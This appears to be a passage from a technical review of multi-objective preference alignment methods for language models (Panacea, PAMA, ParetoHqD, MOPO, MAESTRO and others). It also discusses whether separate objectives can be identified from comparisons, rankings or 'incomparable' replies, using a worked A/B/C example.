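No training step evaluates the averaged network, so an equal average of two experts may not behave like a good compromise. Bone Soups (2025) instead trains the experts on skewed mixtures, such as 70% of one objective and 30% of the other, and adjusts the averaging to match. Lee and colleagues tested several degrees of skew, and the front collapsed for some, including the one they say the original paper recommends.

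Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD, 2024) combines the experts' predictions for each token instead of their parameters. For whole answers, this method is exact if each expert is the optimal policy for its own objective. Each expert's probabilities are then proportional to π₀ exp(r_m/η). Raising them to the power w_m and multiplying across experts gives π₀ exp(w·r/η), up to a constant, which is the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the objectives (own derivation). Working token by token only approximates this, and every expert has to run for every token.

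Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) avoids reinforcement learning. It fits the policy to comparisons on one objective and uses reward models for the others. The form of its loss follows from the same optimal policy. Solve for r₁ and put the difference between two answers into the Bradley–Terry model (own derivation):

$$P_1(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_1}\Big[\eta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}-\sum_{m\ge2}w_m\big(r_m(y_1)-r_m(y_2)\big)\Big]\right)$$

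When a judge finds A more helpful than C but A is also much more harmful, the last term is positive. It provides part of the gap needed to fit the label, so the policy does not need to favour A as much. Each weight vector still requires its own policy.

All these methods aim at the weighted sum or at one objective at a time. None of them has a reason to prefer B.

### One model that takes the weights as input

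Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, train a single model that accepts any weight vector. They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original network alone and learns a small correction to each of its matrices. Panacea writes the correction as a sum of simple components, each with its own strength:

$$W=W_0+U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad \Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k,\;s\,w_1,\dots,s\,w_M)$$

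The first k components are the same for every user. Each of the remaining M components belongs to one objective, and its strength is that objective's weight times a learned scale s. The scale is needed because the other components' strengths were often between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than a weight of 0.5. For each training batch, the method draws a random weight vector, inserts it into every matrix, and maximises either the weighted sum or the Chebyshev objective. Zhong and colleagues tested it with up to ten objectives.

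Because the weights add up to one, every matrix is the weighted average of the matrices the model would use for each objective alone (own derivation). Panacea is therefore a kind of soup, except that it is also trained on the mixtures.

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire front under two assumptions that they call easy to satisfy. The first is that the model can reach the best possible value of the objective for every weight vector, which is a strong requirement for a network whose parameters can only move in a straight line between fixed endpoints. The second is that the policies can represent every distribution over answers. This removes the dents, so the theorem is about the front of averages. In the running example, a model could meet both assumptions without ever giving B.

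Rewards-in-Context, or RiC (2024), instead writes the scores of each training answer into its prompt and trains the model to imitate the answer. A user can then put the scores they want in the prompt.

### Updates that improve every objective

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, an algorithm that doesn't need weights from the user. PAMA is based on an older method for combining gradients. An objective's gradient is the direction of parameter change that improves it fastest. The older method looks for non-negative coefficients cᵢ, adding up to one, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. If this gradient isn't zero, a small step along it improves every objective. If it is zero, the policy is Pareto stationary, which is necessary for Pareto optimality but doesn't guarantee it.

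Comparing gradients with billions of entries is expensive. PAMA replaces each gradient with an advantage Aᵢ, a single number for how much better than expected a sampled output did on objective i. It also sets negative advantages to zero. The problem becomes

$$\min_{c}\Big(\sum_i c_i A_i\Big)^2,\qquad c_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i c_i=1$$

Since no advantage is negative, the best combination is simply the smallest one.

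The derivation treats one sampled output at a time. If the algorithm does the same, it reinforces an answer only when the answer scores higher than expected on every objective, which can stop learning. Suppose the starting policy gives A, B and C equally often, and so averages 0.47 on each objective. A is below average on harmlessness, C is below average on helpfulness, and B is slightly below average on both. Every answer's smallest advantage is therefore zero and the policy never changes, although moving probability from B to A and C would improve both averages (own arithmetic). He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but the policy in this example isn't Pareto stationary. Pareto stationarity requires one set of coefficients for the whole policy, whereas here each answer has its own.

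PAMA also ends at a single point, and nobody chooses which.

He and Maghsudi tested it on three models, each with two objectives:

- GPT-2 (125 million parameters), writing long and positive film reviews
- GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), giving long and humorous answers
- LLaMA-2 7B, giving long and harmless answers

The baselines were MORLHF and MGDA-UB, a version of the older gradient method that needs less computation. The paper reports its results as training curves. With GPT-2, PAMA ended well ahead on both objectives. With GPT-2 XL, MORLHF increased length but hardly improved humour, while MGDA-UB got worse on both. With LLaMA-2, both baselines fluctuated and ended with lower harmlessness scores.

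All the models trained on one A6000 GPU, using about as much compute as ordinary single-objective training. PAMA's claimed reduction from about 10¹² operations to 10 applies only to choosing the coefficients. Length is also an easy second objective because a review can be both long and positive, so these experiments provide little evidence about objectives that conflict as sharply as helpfulness and harmlessness can.

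### Training on answers near the front

In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) change the training data instead of the update. One objection they raise to weighted sums is that very different answers can get the same total. For instance, at equal weights, answers scoring (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) both total 0.5, so a training set selected by the sum can mix different trade-offs.

ParetoHqD replaces the sum with a direction. It draws a ray from the best score on every objective, r^max, towards the point

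$$\mathbf r^{\min}+\mathbf w\odot(\mathbf r^{\max}-\mathbf r^{\min})$$

where ⊙ means multiplying component by component, and selects the answers closest to the ray. In the running example, equal weights give the diagonal from (1, 1) to (0, 0). B lies exactly on it, while A and C are 0.71 away. B is the closest answer for every w between 0.27 and 0.73 (own arithmetic). Since the method selects individual answers rather than averages, it can teach a model to give the compromise itself.

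The full procedure first uses reward models to score every answer in the dataset. It then collects the undominated answers, removes them, and repeats this with the rest until it has enough. For each of 11 weight vectors, it fine-tunes a copy of Llama-2 7B on the 100 collected answers closest to the ray. To reduce overfitting, it then has three of the resulting models answer 10,000 more prompts and trains each copy again on the 50 best-matching new answers.

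The filter compares answers to different prompts. A good answer to a harmless question, with scores of (0.9, 0.9), dominates B even though it would be useless as a reply to B's prompt. The selected data may therefore contain few prompts on which the objectives conflict.

The main test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Gu and colleagues also counted degenerate outputs, meaning those that repeat a short phrase more than three times or contain fewer than five words. Hypervolume is the area of outcomes that a front matches or beats. A later section discusses its weaknesses.

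| Method | Degenerate outputs | GPU hours | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF (5 weight vectors) | 35.39% | 2,272.84 | 0.378 |
| Rewarded Soups | 31.29% | 923.68 | 0.361 |
| MOD | 49.71% | 923.68 | 0.355 |
| MODPO (5 weight vectors) | 13.99% | 514.19 | 0.507 |
| RiC | 41.88% | 132.47 | 0.633 |
| ParetoHqD | 7.03% | 55.87 | 0.753 |

Four of the five baselines produced degenerate text more than 30% of the time, and a high average reward is worth little when so many outputs are broken.

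In Gu and colleagues' ablation, nearly all the reduction in degenerate text came from fine-tuning on a small, high-scoring set. Llama-2 produced degenerate text 18.63% of the time without fine-tuning and 35.74% after fine-tuning on a large set ranked by weighted sum. Fine-tuning on only the 100 best answers by weighted sum lowered the rate to 6.74%, and selecting 100 answers by direction gave 6.11%. Gu and colleagues instead blame weighted sums, which they think expose the model to conflicting patterns. That explanation doesn't fit Rewarded Soups and MOD well either, since each of their experts trained on a single objective.

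The ablation is better evidence that the direction rule improves coverage. Gu and colleagues built a subset of the data whose front has a dent. The direction rule selected training answers from the dent, whereas the weighted sum selected none, and the models trained with the direction rule covered more of the front. They had to build this subset because the front of the original dataset bulged outwards. Unsupported answers like B may therefore be less common than the running example suggests, although a front pooled over all prompts can hide dents in the fronts of individual prompts.

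The main drawback is storage, because every weight vector needs its own model. Training another model takes only about 0.56 GPU hours, since most of the compute goes to generating the extra answers.

### A floor under the other objectives

Most people would struggle to say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, raise this objection to weights and propose minimum levels instead. Their method, MOPO, maximises a primary objective while keeping the others above set floors. Write p(y) for the chance that answer y beats a random alternative on the primary objective, and q_k(y) for the same chance on objective k. The problem is

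$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[p(y)]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[q_k(y)]\ge b_k$$

In the running example, suppose we want the most helpful answer with a harmlessness score of at least 0.4. The best single answer is B, but MOPO applies its floors to the policy's average score. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time also averages 0.4 on harmlessness, and it averages 0.6 on helpfulness, compared with 0.4 for B (own arithmetic). A floor meant to exclude dangerous answers therefore lets the policy give them 60% of the time.

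The solution also has a familiar form:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y)+\sum_k\gamma_k\,q_k(y)}{\eta}\Big)$$

This is the optimal policy for a weighted sum whose weights γ_k the algorithm finds itself, raising them when the policy is below a floor. MOPO lets the developer state a trade-off more naturally, but it can reach only the policies that a weighted sum can.

Like the Borda count, win rates ignore how much better one answer is than another. Against a random answer from the example, A wins 83% of the time on helpfulness and 17% on harmlessness, and C does the reverse. B wins half the time on both, which puts it on the line between A and C. These figures count an answer compared with itself as half a win (own arithmetic).

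MOPO tests each floor against a pessimistic estimate, because estimates from a finite dataset can be too optimistic. It also resets the floors during training to a fraction of what the policy recently achieved, because nobody knows which floors are feasible. With a fraction of 0.9, ten resets could in principle lower a floor to 35% of its original level (own arithmetic). A developer with a fixed safety requirement would need to turn the resets off.

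Agnihotri and colleagues first tested MOPO on a toy problem with a known Pareto front. MOPO came close to the front, while ordinary DPO missed large parts of it when trained on one objective, on pairs where both objectives gave the same ranking, or on labels generated from a weighted sum. The researchers then trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters for 10,000 steps each, on helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and summarisation. The baselines included RiC, MODPO and PARM, a method that trains one reward model for all the objectives.

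With phi-1.5, a small model, MOPO scored 0.29 on helpfulness and 0.26 on harmlessness, against 0.28 and 0.24 for PARM. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.02 to 0.05, so these results are practically equal. With OpenChat-3.5, MOPO had a larger lead, scoring 0.43 and 0.41 against PARM's 0.38 and 0.37. The next table shows the three-objective test, which used Zephyr-7B.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
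|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| RiC | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Training on helpfulness alone worsened performance on the other two objectives. MOPO dominates RiC and MODPO but not PARM, which was less harmful. Choosing between MOPO and PARM therefore requires weighting the objectives, which MOPO was meant to avoid.

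### Training hardest on the weights that do worst

A model that accepts weights in its prompt must be trained on a sample of them, and Lee and colleagues show that the sampling distribution affects the results. They drew weight vectors from a Dirichlet distribution, which for two objectives is a Beta distribution over the weight on one of them. Beta(5,5), which concentrates on balanced weights, was the best of three fixed distributions for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the Pareto front nearly collapsed.

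Their method, MAESTRO, lets an adversary choose the distribution during training. The policy π maximises its average weighted score while the adversary adjusts the Dirichlet parameters α to minimise it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\boldsymbol\alpha}\;\mathbb E_{\mathbf w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)}\big[\mathbf w\cdot \mathbf J(\pi(\cdot\mid\mathbf w))\big]$$

Worst-case training is useful because training on an average can sacrifice performance on a small group of weight vectors. Suppose 10% of the weight vectors are hard to perform well on. A change that gains one point on the other 90% and loses one point on these raises the average by 0.8 (own arithmetic), so it counts as an improvement in average training but not in worst-case training. The adversary controls a distribution rather than a single weight vector because the worst vector could change abruptly from one step to the next.

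Each round of training has three steps.

1. The algorithm draws eight weight vectors from the current distribution and writes each into a prompt, in words such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The policy answers, and the reward models score the answers. To stop an objective with large numbers from dominating, the algorithm converts each score into an approximate rank among the eight. The payoff R_j is the weighted sum of these ranks.

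2. The algorithm updates the distribution:

$$g_i=\frac18\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j-\bar R)\Big(\log w_{j,i}-\psi(\alpha_i)+\psi\big(\textstyle\sum_k\alpha_k\big)\Big),\qquad \alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-a\,g_i}$$

3. It draws new weight vectors for 64 prompts and trains the policy on the raw weighted sum with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

In the update, R̄ is the average payoff, ψ is the digamma function and a is the step size. The second bracket is positive when objective i has an unusually large weight. If such weights come with low payoffs, g_i is negative and α_i rises, which makes large weights on objective i more common. Each update changes the distribution gradually. For example, if two samples have weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and payoffs 0.4 and 0.6, a step size of 0.1 moves α from (1, 1) to about (1.011, 0.989) (own arithmetic).

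Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 7B on dialogue and summarisation. The next table shows the results for BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts mostly invite harmful answers. "Worst score" is the lowest weighted score over the eleven weight vectors, and the GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Worst score, harmless–helpful | Worst score, humour–helpful | GPU hours |
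|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 0.41 | 0.67 | at least 18.78 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO's leads are much larger than the variation over five runs. It also matched or beat the MORLHF policies with less than a tenth of the compute. When Lee and colleagues rescored the existing answers with reward models that no method had trained on, MAESTRO stayed ahead and RiC fell far behind. The Panacea result may be less reliable because they had to reimplement the method.

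The advantage mostly disappeared on summarisation. MAESTRO and Bone Soups had nearly equal hypervolumes, 1.48 and 1.47, and MAESTRO's worst score was lower than those of Bone Soups, RiC and Rewarded Soups. The two objectives, summary quality and faithfulness to the original post, hardly conflict. Their reward models ranked pairs of answers the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figure was 26%. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly the same answers for all weights.

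The adversary's contribution is less clear. Replacing it with fixed distributions reduced performance modestly for harmlessness and helpfulness but substantially for humour and helpfulness. Much of MAESTRO's advantage on the first pair may therefore come from training a prompted model with reinforcement learning, which doesn't require an adversary.

The adversary may not be finding undertrained weights, either, because even a perfect policy scores less at balanced weights when objectives conflict. In the running example, the best possible score is 1 at the pure weights and 0.5 at equal weights, so the adversary would move towards the middle however well the policy was trained there. A better target would be the gap between the policy's score and the best possible score, but measuring that requires the compute-intensive separate runs that MAESTRO is meant to replace. Lee and colleagues report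 that the adversary concentrates on the interior. This makes its success on humour and helpfulness puzzling, because a fixed distribution centred on balanced weights did worst there. The gradual shift from a uniform start may explain the difference.

These numbers differ greatly from those of Gu and colleagues, although both teams used 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. RiC clearly beat Rewarded Soups in one paper and clearly lost to it in the other. One MORLHF run took about 455 GPU hours in one paper and 9 in the other (own arithmetic). The longer run used a dataset about five times larger, which explains only part of the difference. A method's rank or GPU time in one of these papers is therefore a poor guide to how it would do in another set-up.

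MAESTRO still trains on a weighted sum, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only supported points. But one of their examples shows a blend within a single answer. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model gives a list if prompted for pure helpfulness and refuses if prompted for pure harmlessness. At equal weights, it gives a list and adds that hunters should check local laws and get a licence. The warning reduces helpfulness only slightly, so this answer probably lies beyond the line between the two extremes, where a weighted sum can find it.

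## Can the separate objectives be recovered from comparisons alone?

Pareto methods need a separate score for each objective, but yes-or-no comparisons aren't always enough to recover these scores. Suppose that in the running example, 20% of the judgments are based on helpfulness and 80% come from people who click at random. Random clicks favour each answer half the time, so every pair still splits 60/40 (own arithmetic). The data therefore look the same as the original population's, even though no one in this population judges by harmlessness.

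*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that if two models of the judges give the same probabilities for every yes-or-no answer, no finite set of anonymous comparisons can tell them apart. These comparisons do show which answer people favour overall.

Asking the same person more than once helps, but may not be enough. Suppose that in one population, a fifth of the people choose A over C 90% of the time, and the rest choose C over A 60% of the time. In a second population, A and C swap roles. If everyone answers twice, both populations produce the same data, with 29% choosing A twice, 29% choosing C twice and 42% choosing each once. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, A has the higher average score in the first population and C in the second (own arithmetic). *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs such pairs of populations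 for a given number of repeats.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) looks for objectives in the answers instead. It finds the directions in which a reward model's internal vectors for chosen and rejected answers vary most, and turns each direction into a separate score. Each direction's sign is arbitrary, so the method also uses its reverse. A small reward model with 2,048 dimensions therefore yields 4,096 scores, and further examples from a user determine which ones to use. These directions describe how answers vary, and they may not match any objective that judges care about.

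Recovering the objectives more reliably requires extra information. The methods below start with those that require the most, a rating for every objective, and end with one that only adds an extra reply judges can give to an ordinary comparison.

### Ratings for each objective

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, adds two parts to a language model. A regression layer learns to predict people's and other models' ratings of an answer on 19 qualities, such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. A gating layer reads only the prompt and outputs non-negative weights that add up to one. Apart from a correction for verbosity, the final score is the weighted sum

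$$r(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i(x,y)$$

The gating layer learns from ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The ratings therefore define the objectives, and the comparisons only determine how much each objective counts for a given prompt. Since the weights are the same for every answer to a prompt, ArmoRM's weighted sum could not rank B first in the running example.

Ratings are expensive, so models that predict them often have little training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train both kinds of score together. Their model, SMORM, turns each answer into one internal vector f. A vector v converts f into a single score, and a matrix V converts it into a score for each objective. With t for the ratings, the loss is

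$$-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\mathbf v^{\top}(f(x,y_w)-f(x,y_l))\big)\big]+\mathbb E\,\big\|V^{\top}f(x,y)-\mathbf t\big\|^2$$

The first average is over comparisons and the second is over rated answers, which can come from different datasets.

They built SMORM on a 2-billion-parameter model and used it to train a policy and to select the best of up to 405 answers, with prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. They then scored the results with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. SMORM did better than the alternatives in both tests. Its single score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the scores for each objective, which suggests that the ratings helped by improving the shared vector. When they trained the two kinds of model separately and combined the scores, the selected answers were worse than those chosen by an ordinary reward model. Because the 7-billion-parameter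 model gives only one score per answer, the results show that SMORM is harder to exploit but not that its separate objectives are accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that an answer's average score across the objectives, r_m, is at least c·r_s − ε, where r_s is its single score and c and ε are constants. They conclude that a high single score guarantees respectable quality on the objectives. But they assume that the internal vectors are bounded, and under that assumption any two linear scores satisfy such an inequality if ε is large enough (own derivation), so the bound is informative only when ε is small. The bound also applies only to the average, so an answer with a high single score could still be terrible on some objectives.

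### Comparisons under stated weights

A developer can avoid ratings by telling the judge how much each objective should count. In Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, each comparison comes with a weight vector, and the judge states which of two recorded behaviours is better under those weights. A reward model with one output per objective learns from the replies through the Bradley–Terry model. For two answers, this gives

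$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid \mathbf w)=\sigma\big(\mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf r(y_1)-\mathbf r(y_2))\big)$$

Comparing A and C under different weights reveals the gap between them on each objective. Suppose the log odds of preferring A are 0.5 when helpfulness has 75% of the weight and harmlessness has 25%, and −0.5 when the weights are swapped. Then A must be ahead by 1 on helpfulness and behind by 1 on harmlessness (own arithmetic).

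Recovering the separate objectives from comparisons relies on the judge being somewhat inconsistent. A judge who always picks the option with the higher weighted sum reveals only the weights at which the choice flips. For A against B, the choice flips when helpfulness has 40% of the weight. This shows that A's loss on harmlessness is two thirds of its gain on helpfulness, but not how large either one is (own arithmetic).

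Mu and colleagues prove that a judge who answers under enough weight vectors can guide the learner to policies across the Pareto front. For each weight vector, their procedure keeps every policy that no other policy beats. It finds what they call the convex Pareto frontier, so it misses unsupported options such as B. They also prove that maximising the learned reward gives the optimal policy if that reward matches the judge's preferences perfectly.

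On standard multi-objective tasks, training on the learned reward worked about as well as training on the true reward function. It worked better on an energy-management task and a simulated highway. A learned reward can't contain more information about the objectives than the true one, so the advantage probably came from the learned reward being easier to optimise, or from chance.

Drago and colleagues object that stated weights are too demanding for the judge, who has to put numbers on the objectives before combining them. A developer could use only the extreme weights, which reduces the questions to "Which is more helpful?" and "Which is less harmful?", as in the PKU-SafeRLHF data. But then the scale of each learned score depends on how consistently people answer the corresponding question. Equal weights on the two scores need not mean that helpfulness and harmlessness matter equally (own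 derivation).

### Rankings of several answers

Rankings can reveal hidden groups of judges without anyone naming an objective. If the judges in the running example rank all three answers, 60% give the order A, B, C and 40% give C, B, A. If the judges are careless instead, so that 80% of the rankings are random and the rest are A, B, C, that order appears 33% of the time and each of the other five appears 13% of the time (own arithmetic). B never comes first in the original population but comes first more than a quarter of the time in the careless one. Rankings contain this extra information because each one records several choices by the same judge.

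Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, model judges as a mixture of groups, each with its own reward function. Within a group, a judge builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best remaining option, with probabilities proportional to exp(r). If a share p_m of the rankings comes from group m, the probability of ranking K options in the order y₁, …, y_K is

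$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\sum_m p_m\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_m(y_i)}}{\sum_{j\ge i}e^{r_m(y_j)}}$$

With two options and one group, this model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The rankings aren't labeled by group, so the learner has to infer the groups' shares and reward functions together.

Extending an earlier theorem by Zhao, Piech and Xia, the team shows that unlimited rankings of K options identify a mixture, apart from exceptional cases, if the number of groups is at most

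$$\left\lfloor\frac{K-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Two groups therefore need rankings of six options, and eight options are enough for up to six groups. These numbers guarantee identification, but shorter rankings can be enough in particular cases, as the three-answer example shows. The failures for pairs are likewise constructed cases, which rule out a general guarantee but don't prove that pairs always fail.

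Some developers already collect rankings that are long enough. Ouyang and colleagues did, but they split each ranking into pairs, which discarded the evidence that one person made all those choices.

Myers and colleagues first tested the method on 100 simulated pairs of judges, who answered 15 questions by ranking six trajectories each. The error of a two-group model fell as the answers came in. The typical error of a model with one reward function hardly changed, and its average error grew because it failed badly when the two judges wanted very different things. The researchers then ran two studies with people:

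- 24 participants ranked attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. For each ranking, a hidden instruction asked them either to favour soft landings or to favour staying in the air.
- 26 participants, in pairs, ranked ways for a robot to put a banana on one of three shelves, according to their own preferences.

These studies mainly compared how well the learned mixture predicted ten further rankings under two ways of choosing the questions. In the first study, choosing the most informative questions reduced the number of rankings needed by about 35%. Neither result directly shows that the two learned reward functions matched what the people wanted.

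The method also requires the number of groups as an input, although one could try several numbers and compare the fit. More fundamentally, it recovers groups of judges rather than objectives. The groups match the objectives in the running example because each judgment is based on a single objective. If every judge weighed helpfulness and harmlessness in the same proportions, there would be only one group, and its reward function would be a blend of the two objectives.

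### A reply for incomparable answers

A single judge who weighs several objectives can reveal a conflict by declining to choose. Drago and colleagues build a model of this, which they call the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model. It covers their four replies: better, worse, equal and incomparable. Write d₁, …, d_M for the utility gaps between the two options on the M objectives, and d̄ for their average. Each reply gets a score:

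$$h_{\text{better}}=\tfrac12\sum_i d_i,\qquad h_{\text{worse}}=-\tfrac12\sum_i d_i$$

$$h_{\text{equal}}=a,\qquad h_{\text{incomparable}}=\gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}+b$$

The probability of a reply is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. The parameters a and b describe how readily the judge calls options equal or incomparable, respectively, and γ describes how sensitive the judge is to conflict. The square root measures how unevenly the gaps are spread across the objectives. With one objective and no "equal" or "incomparable" replies, the model is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

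The table gives the probabilities for two objectives with a = 0.5, b = 0 and γ = 1 (own arithmetic).

| Utility gaps | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (2, 0) | 31% | 4% | 19% | 46% |

The first three rows are sensible, and the second and third distinguish a conflict from a tie.

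In the last row, the first option Pareto-dominates the second, but the judge's most likely reply is that they are incomparable. This happens because the score for "incomparable" depends on how much the gaps differ from one another, even when none of them is negative. With two objectives, keeping γ below 1/√2, or about 0.71, prevents this. At γ = 0.5, the judge calls the dominating option better 40% of the time and the pair incomparable 30% of the time. With three objectives, γ has to be between 0.31 and 0.61 to make "incomparable" the most likely reply in every strong conflict while keeping it less likely than "better" whenever one option dominates. With four or more, no value of γ does both.

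Psychological research supports letting judges answer "incomparable". Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 finding by Tversky and Shafir that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict. In a 2022 study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who were allowed to defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. However, Dhar found in 1997 that people also defer when options are about equally attractive, so real judges may confuse "equal" with "incomparable". They may also answer "incomparable" because a question is unclear. The model attributes all "incomparable" replies beyond the constant tendency b to conflict.

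### Why training can get stuck

When a loss is convex, any minimum that training reaches is the best one. Drago and colleagues prove that the loss cannot be convex in this setting for any model that meets four basic requirements. The most likely reply must be "better" when the first option is far ahead on every objective, "worse" when it is far behind on every objective, "equal" when there is no gap, and "incomparable" when each option is far ahead on something.

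The proof assumes that the loss for every reply is convex and derives a contradiction. Consider gaps of the form (x, −x).

1. Far out in both directions, "incomparable" is the most likely of four replies, so its probability stays above one quarter. Its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, then has a finite limit at both ends. A convex function with finite limits at both ends of a line is constant, so the probability of "incomparable" has the same value p everywhere on the line.
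2. At x = 0, "equal" is more likely than "incomparable", so p is less than one half. Far out, "equal" has to be less likely than p. A convex loss allows this fall only if the probability of "equal" goes to zero.
3. "Better" and "worse" then share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Both have to stay below p, so each has a probability above 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses also have finite limits at both ends, so their probabilities are constant too.
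4. The probability of "equal" is therefore constant, and it has to be zero. But "equal" was supposed to be the most likely reply at x = 0.

In the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model, only the "incomparable" replies cause this problem. For each one, the learner must infer which option is ahead on which objective, and it can settle on a wrong combination of these assignments. With two objectives, the loss is convex once the assignments are fixed, so Drago and colleagues minimize it separately for each possible combination and keep the best result. The number of combinations grows only polynomially with the amount of data when the number of features describing each option is fixed. No efficient procedure is known for three or more objectives.

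If training reaches the best minimum, the gap between the predicted and true reply probabilities shrinks as the data grow. For any other minimum, the error bound has an additional term that more data don't reduce. This term is proportional to how often the judge replies "incomparable", so the guarantee is weakest when the objectives often conflict.

### Which objectives come back

Even perfect knowledge of the reply probabilities leaves some questions open. With two objectives, the log odds are

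$$\log\frac{P(\text{better})}{P(\text{worse})}=d_1+d_2,\qquad \log\frac{P(\text{incomparable})}{P(\text{equal})}=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2}\,|d_1-d_2|+b-a$$

The replies thus determine the sum of the two gaps and, after accounting for a and b, the size of their difference multiplied by γ. They don't determine the sign of the difference for a single pair, but combining pairs can show whether two differences have the same sign. In the running example, the difference has size 1 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 2 for A against C. The first two must have the same sign, because with opposite signs they would add up to 0 for A against C, not 2 (own arithmetic).

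Drago and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently varied comparisons and utilities that are linear in known features, the replies determine two objectives except for their labels and the scale of their conflict. A person can easily assign the labels by looking at a few scores to see which objective is helpfulness. The scale is harder to recover because halving γ and doubling every difference leaves all the replies unchanged, so the developer has to choose a value for γ.

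If the chosen γ is twice the judge's true value, the learner halves the conflict, moving A from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25) and C from (0, 1) to (0.25, 0.75), while B stays at (0.4, 0.4). If the chosen γ is five times too high, A moves to (0.6, 0.4) and dominates B, so B, the compromise, disappears from the Pareto front. If γ is too low, the learner exaggerates conflicts and can put dominated answers on the front (own arithmetic).

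Drago and colleagues recommend setting γ at least as high as its true value. For two objectives, they prove that every policy that maximises a weighted sum of the learned scores also maximises some weighted sum of the true ones. But if γ is too high, these policies cover only the middle of the Pareto front. If γ is twice its true value, for example, a developer who asks for pure helpfulness gets the policy that is best for a weighting of 75% helpfulness and 25% harmlessness (own arithmetic).

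With three or more objectives, the judge's replies reveal only the sum of the gaps and their overall spread, and infinitely many sets of objectives have the same sum and spread. For example, replacing each gap with twice the average gap minus the original gap changes neither. With two objectives, this just swaps the gaps. With three, it turns gaps of (3, 0, 0) into (−1, 2, 2). In the first case one option dominates the other, and in the second each option is better on at least one objective (own arithmetic). The judge's replies are the same in both cases, so more comparisons can't settle which description is right.

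The recovered front is still partly reliable. The sum of the objectives is always correct, and so is the policy that weights them equally. If γ is not too low, weight vectors close enough to equal weights also give policies that are truly Pareto optimal. For three objectives, this region covers about 60% of all weight vectors. Outside it, another policy might be better on every objective. When γ is exactly right and all the weight is on one learned objective, the guarantee allows another policy to be better on every objective by up to a quarter of the widest objective's range (calculated here from the paper's theorem). All these guarantees concern weighted sums of the objectives.

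Drago and colleagues illustrated the theory in a simulated grid of 25 cells. Their learner received 5,000 comparisons between random 20-step walks. With two objectives, reaching a corner cell and staying near the top row, the learner recovered the corner reward almost exactly and the pattern of the row reward up to a constant. The researchers then added a third objective, avoiding the cells next to two obstacles. Some of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two learned objectives, and the learned row objective rewarded reaching the corner, which fits the theory.

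The learner had considerable help in the illustration. A program generated the replies from the same model the learner was fitting, and the learner was given the number of objectives and the true γ. The researchers also used the true rewards to match the learned objectives to the original ones. They leave experiments with irrational judges, or with judges who don't follow the model, to future work.

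## How do experiments test whether a blend has been captured?

In a simulation, researchers can compare a learned preference with the rule that generated the labels. With real judges nobody knows the true blend, so researchers have used stand-ins such as the proportions in a set of demonstrations, the weights in a prompt and the split in a panel's votes. These tests measure different things, and on some of them a model that switches between extremes scores better than one that blends.

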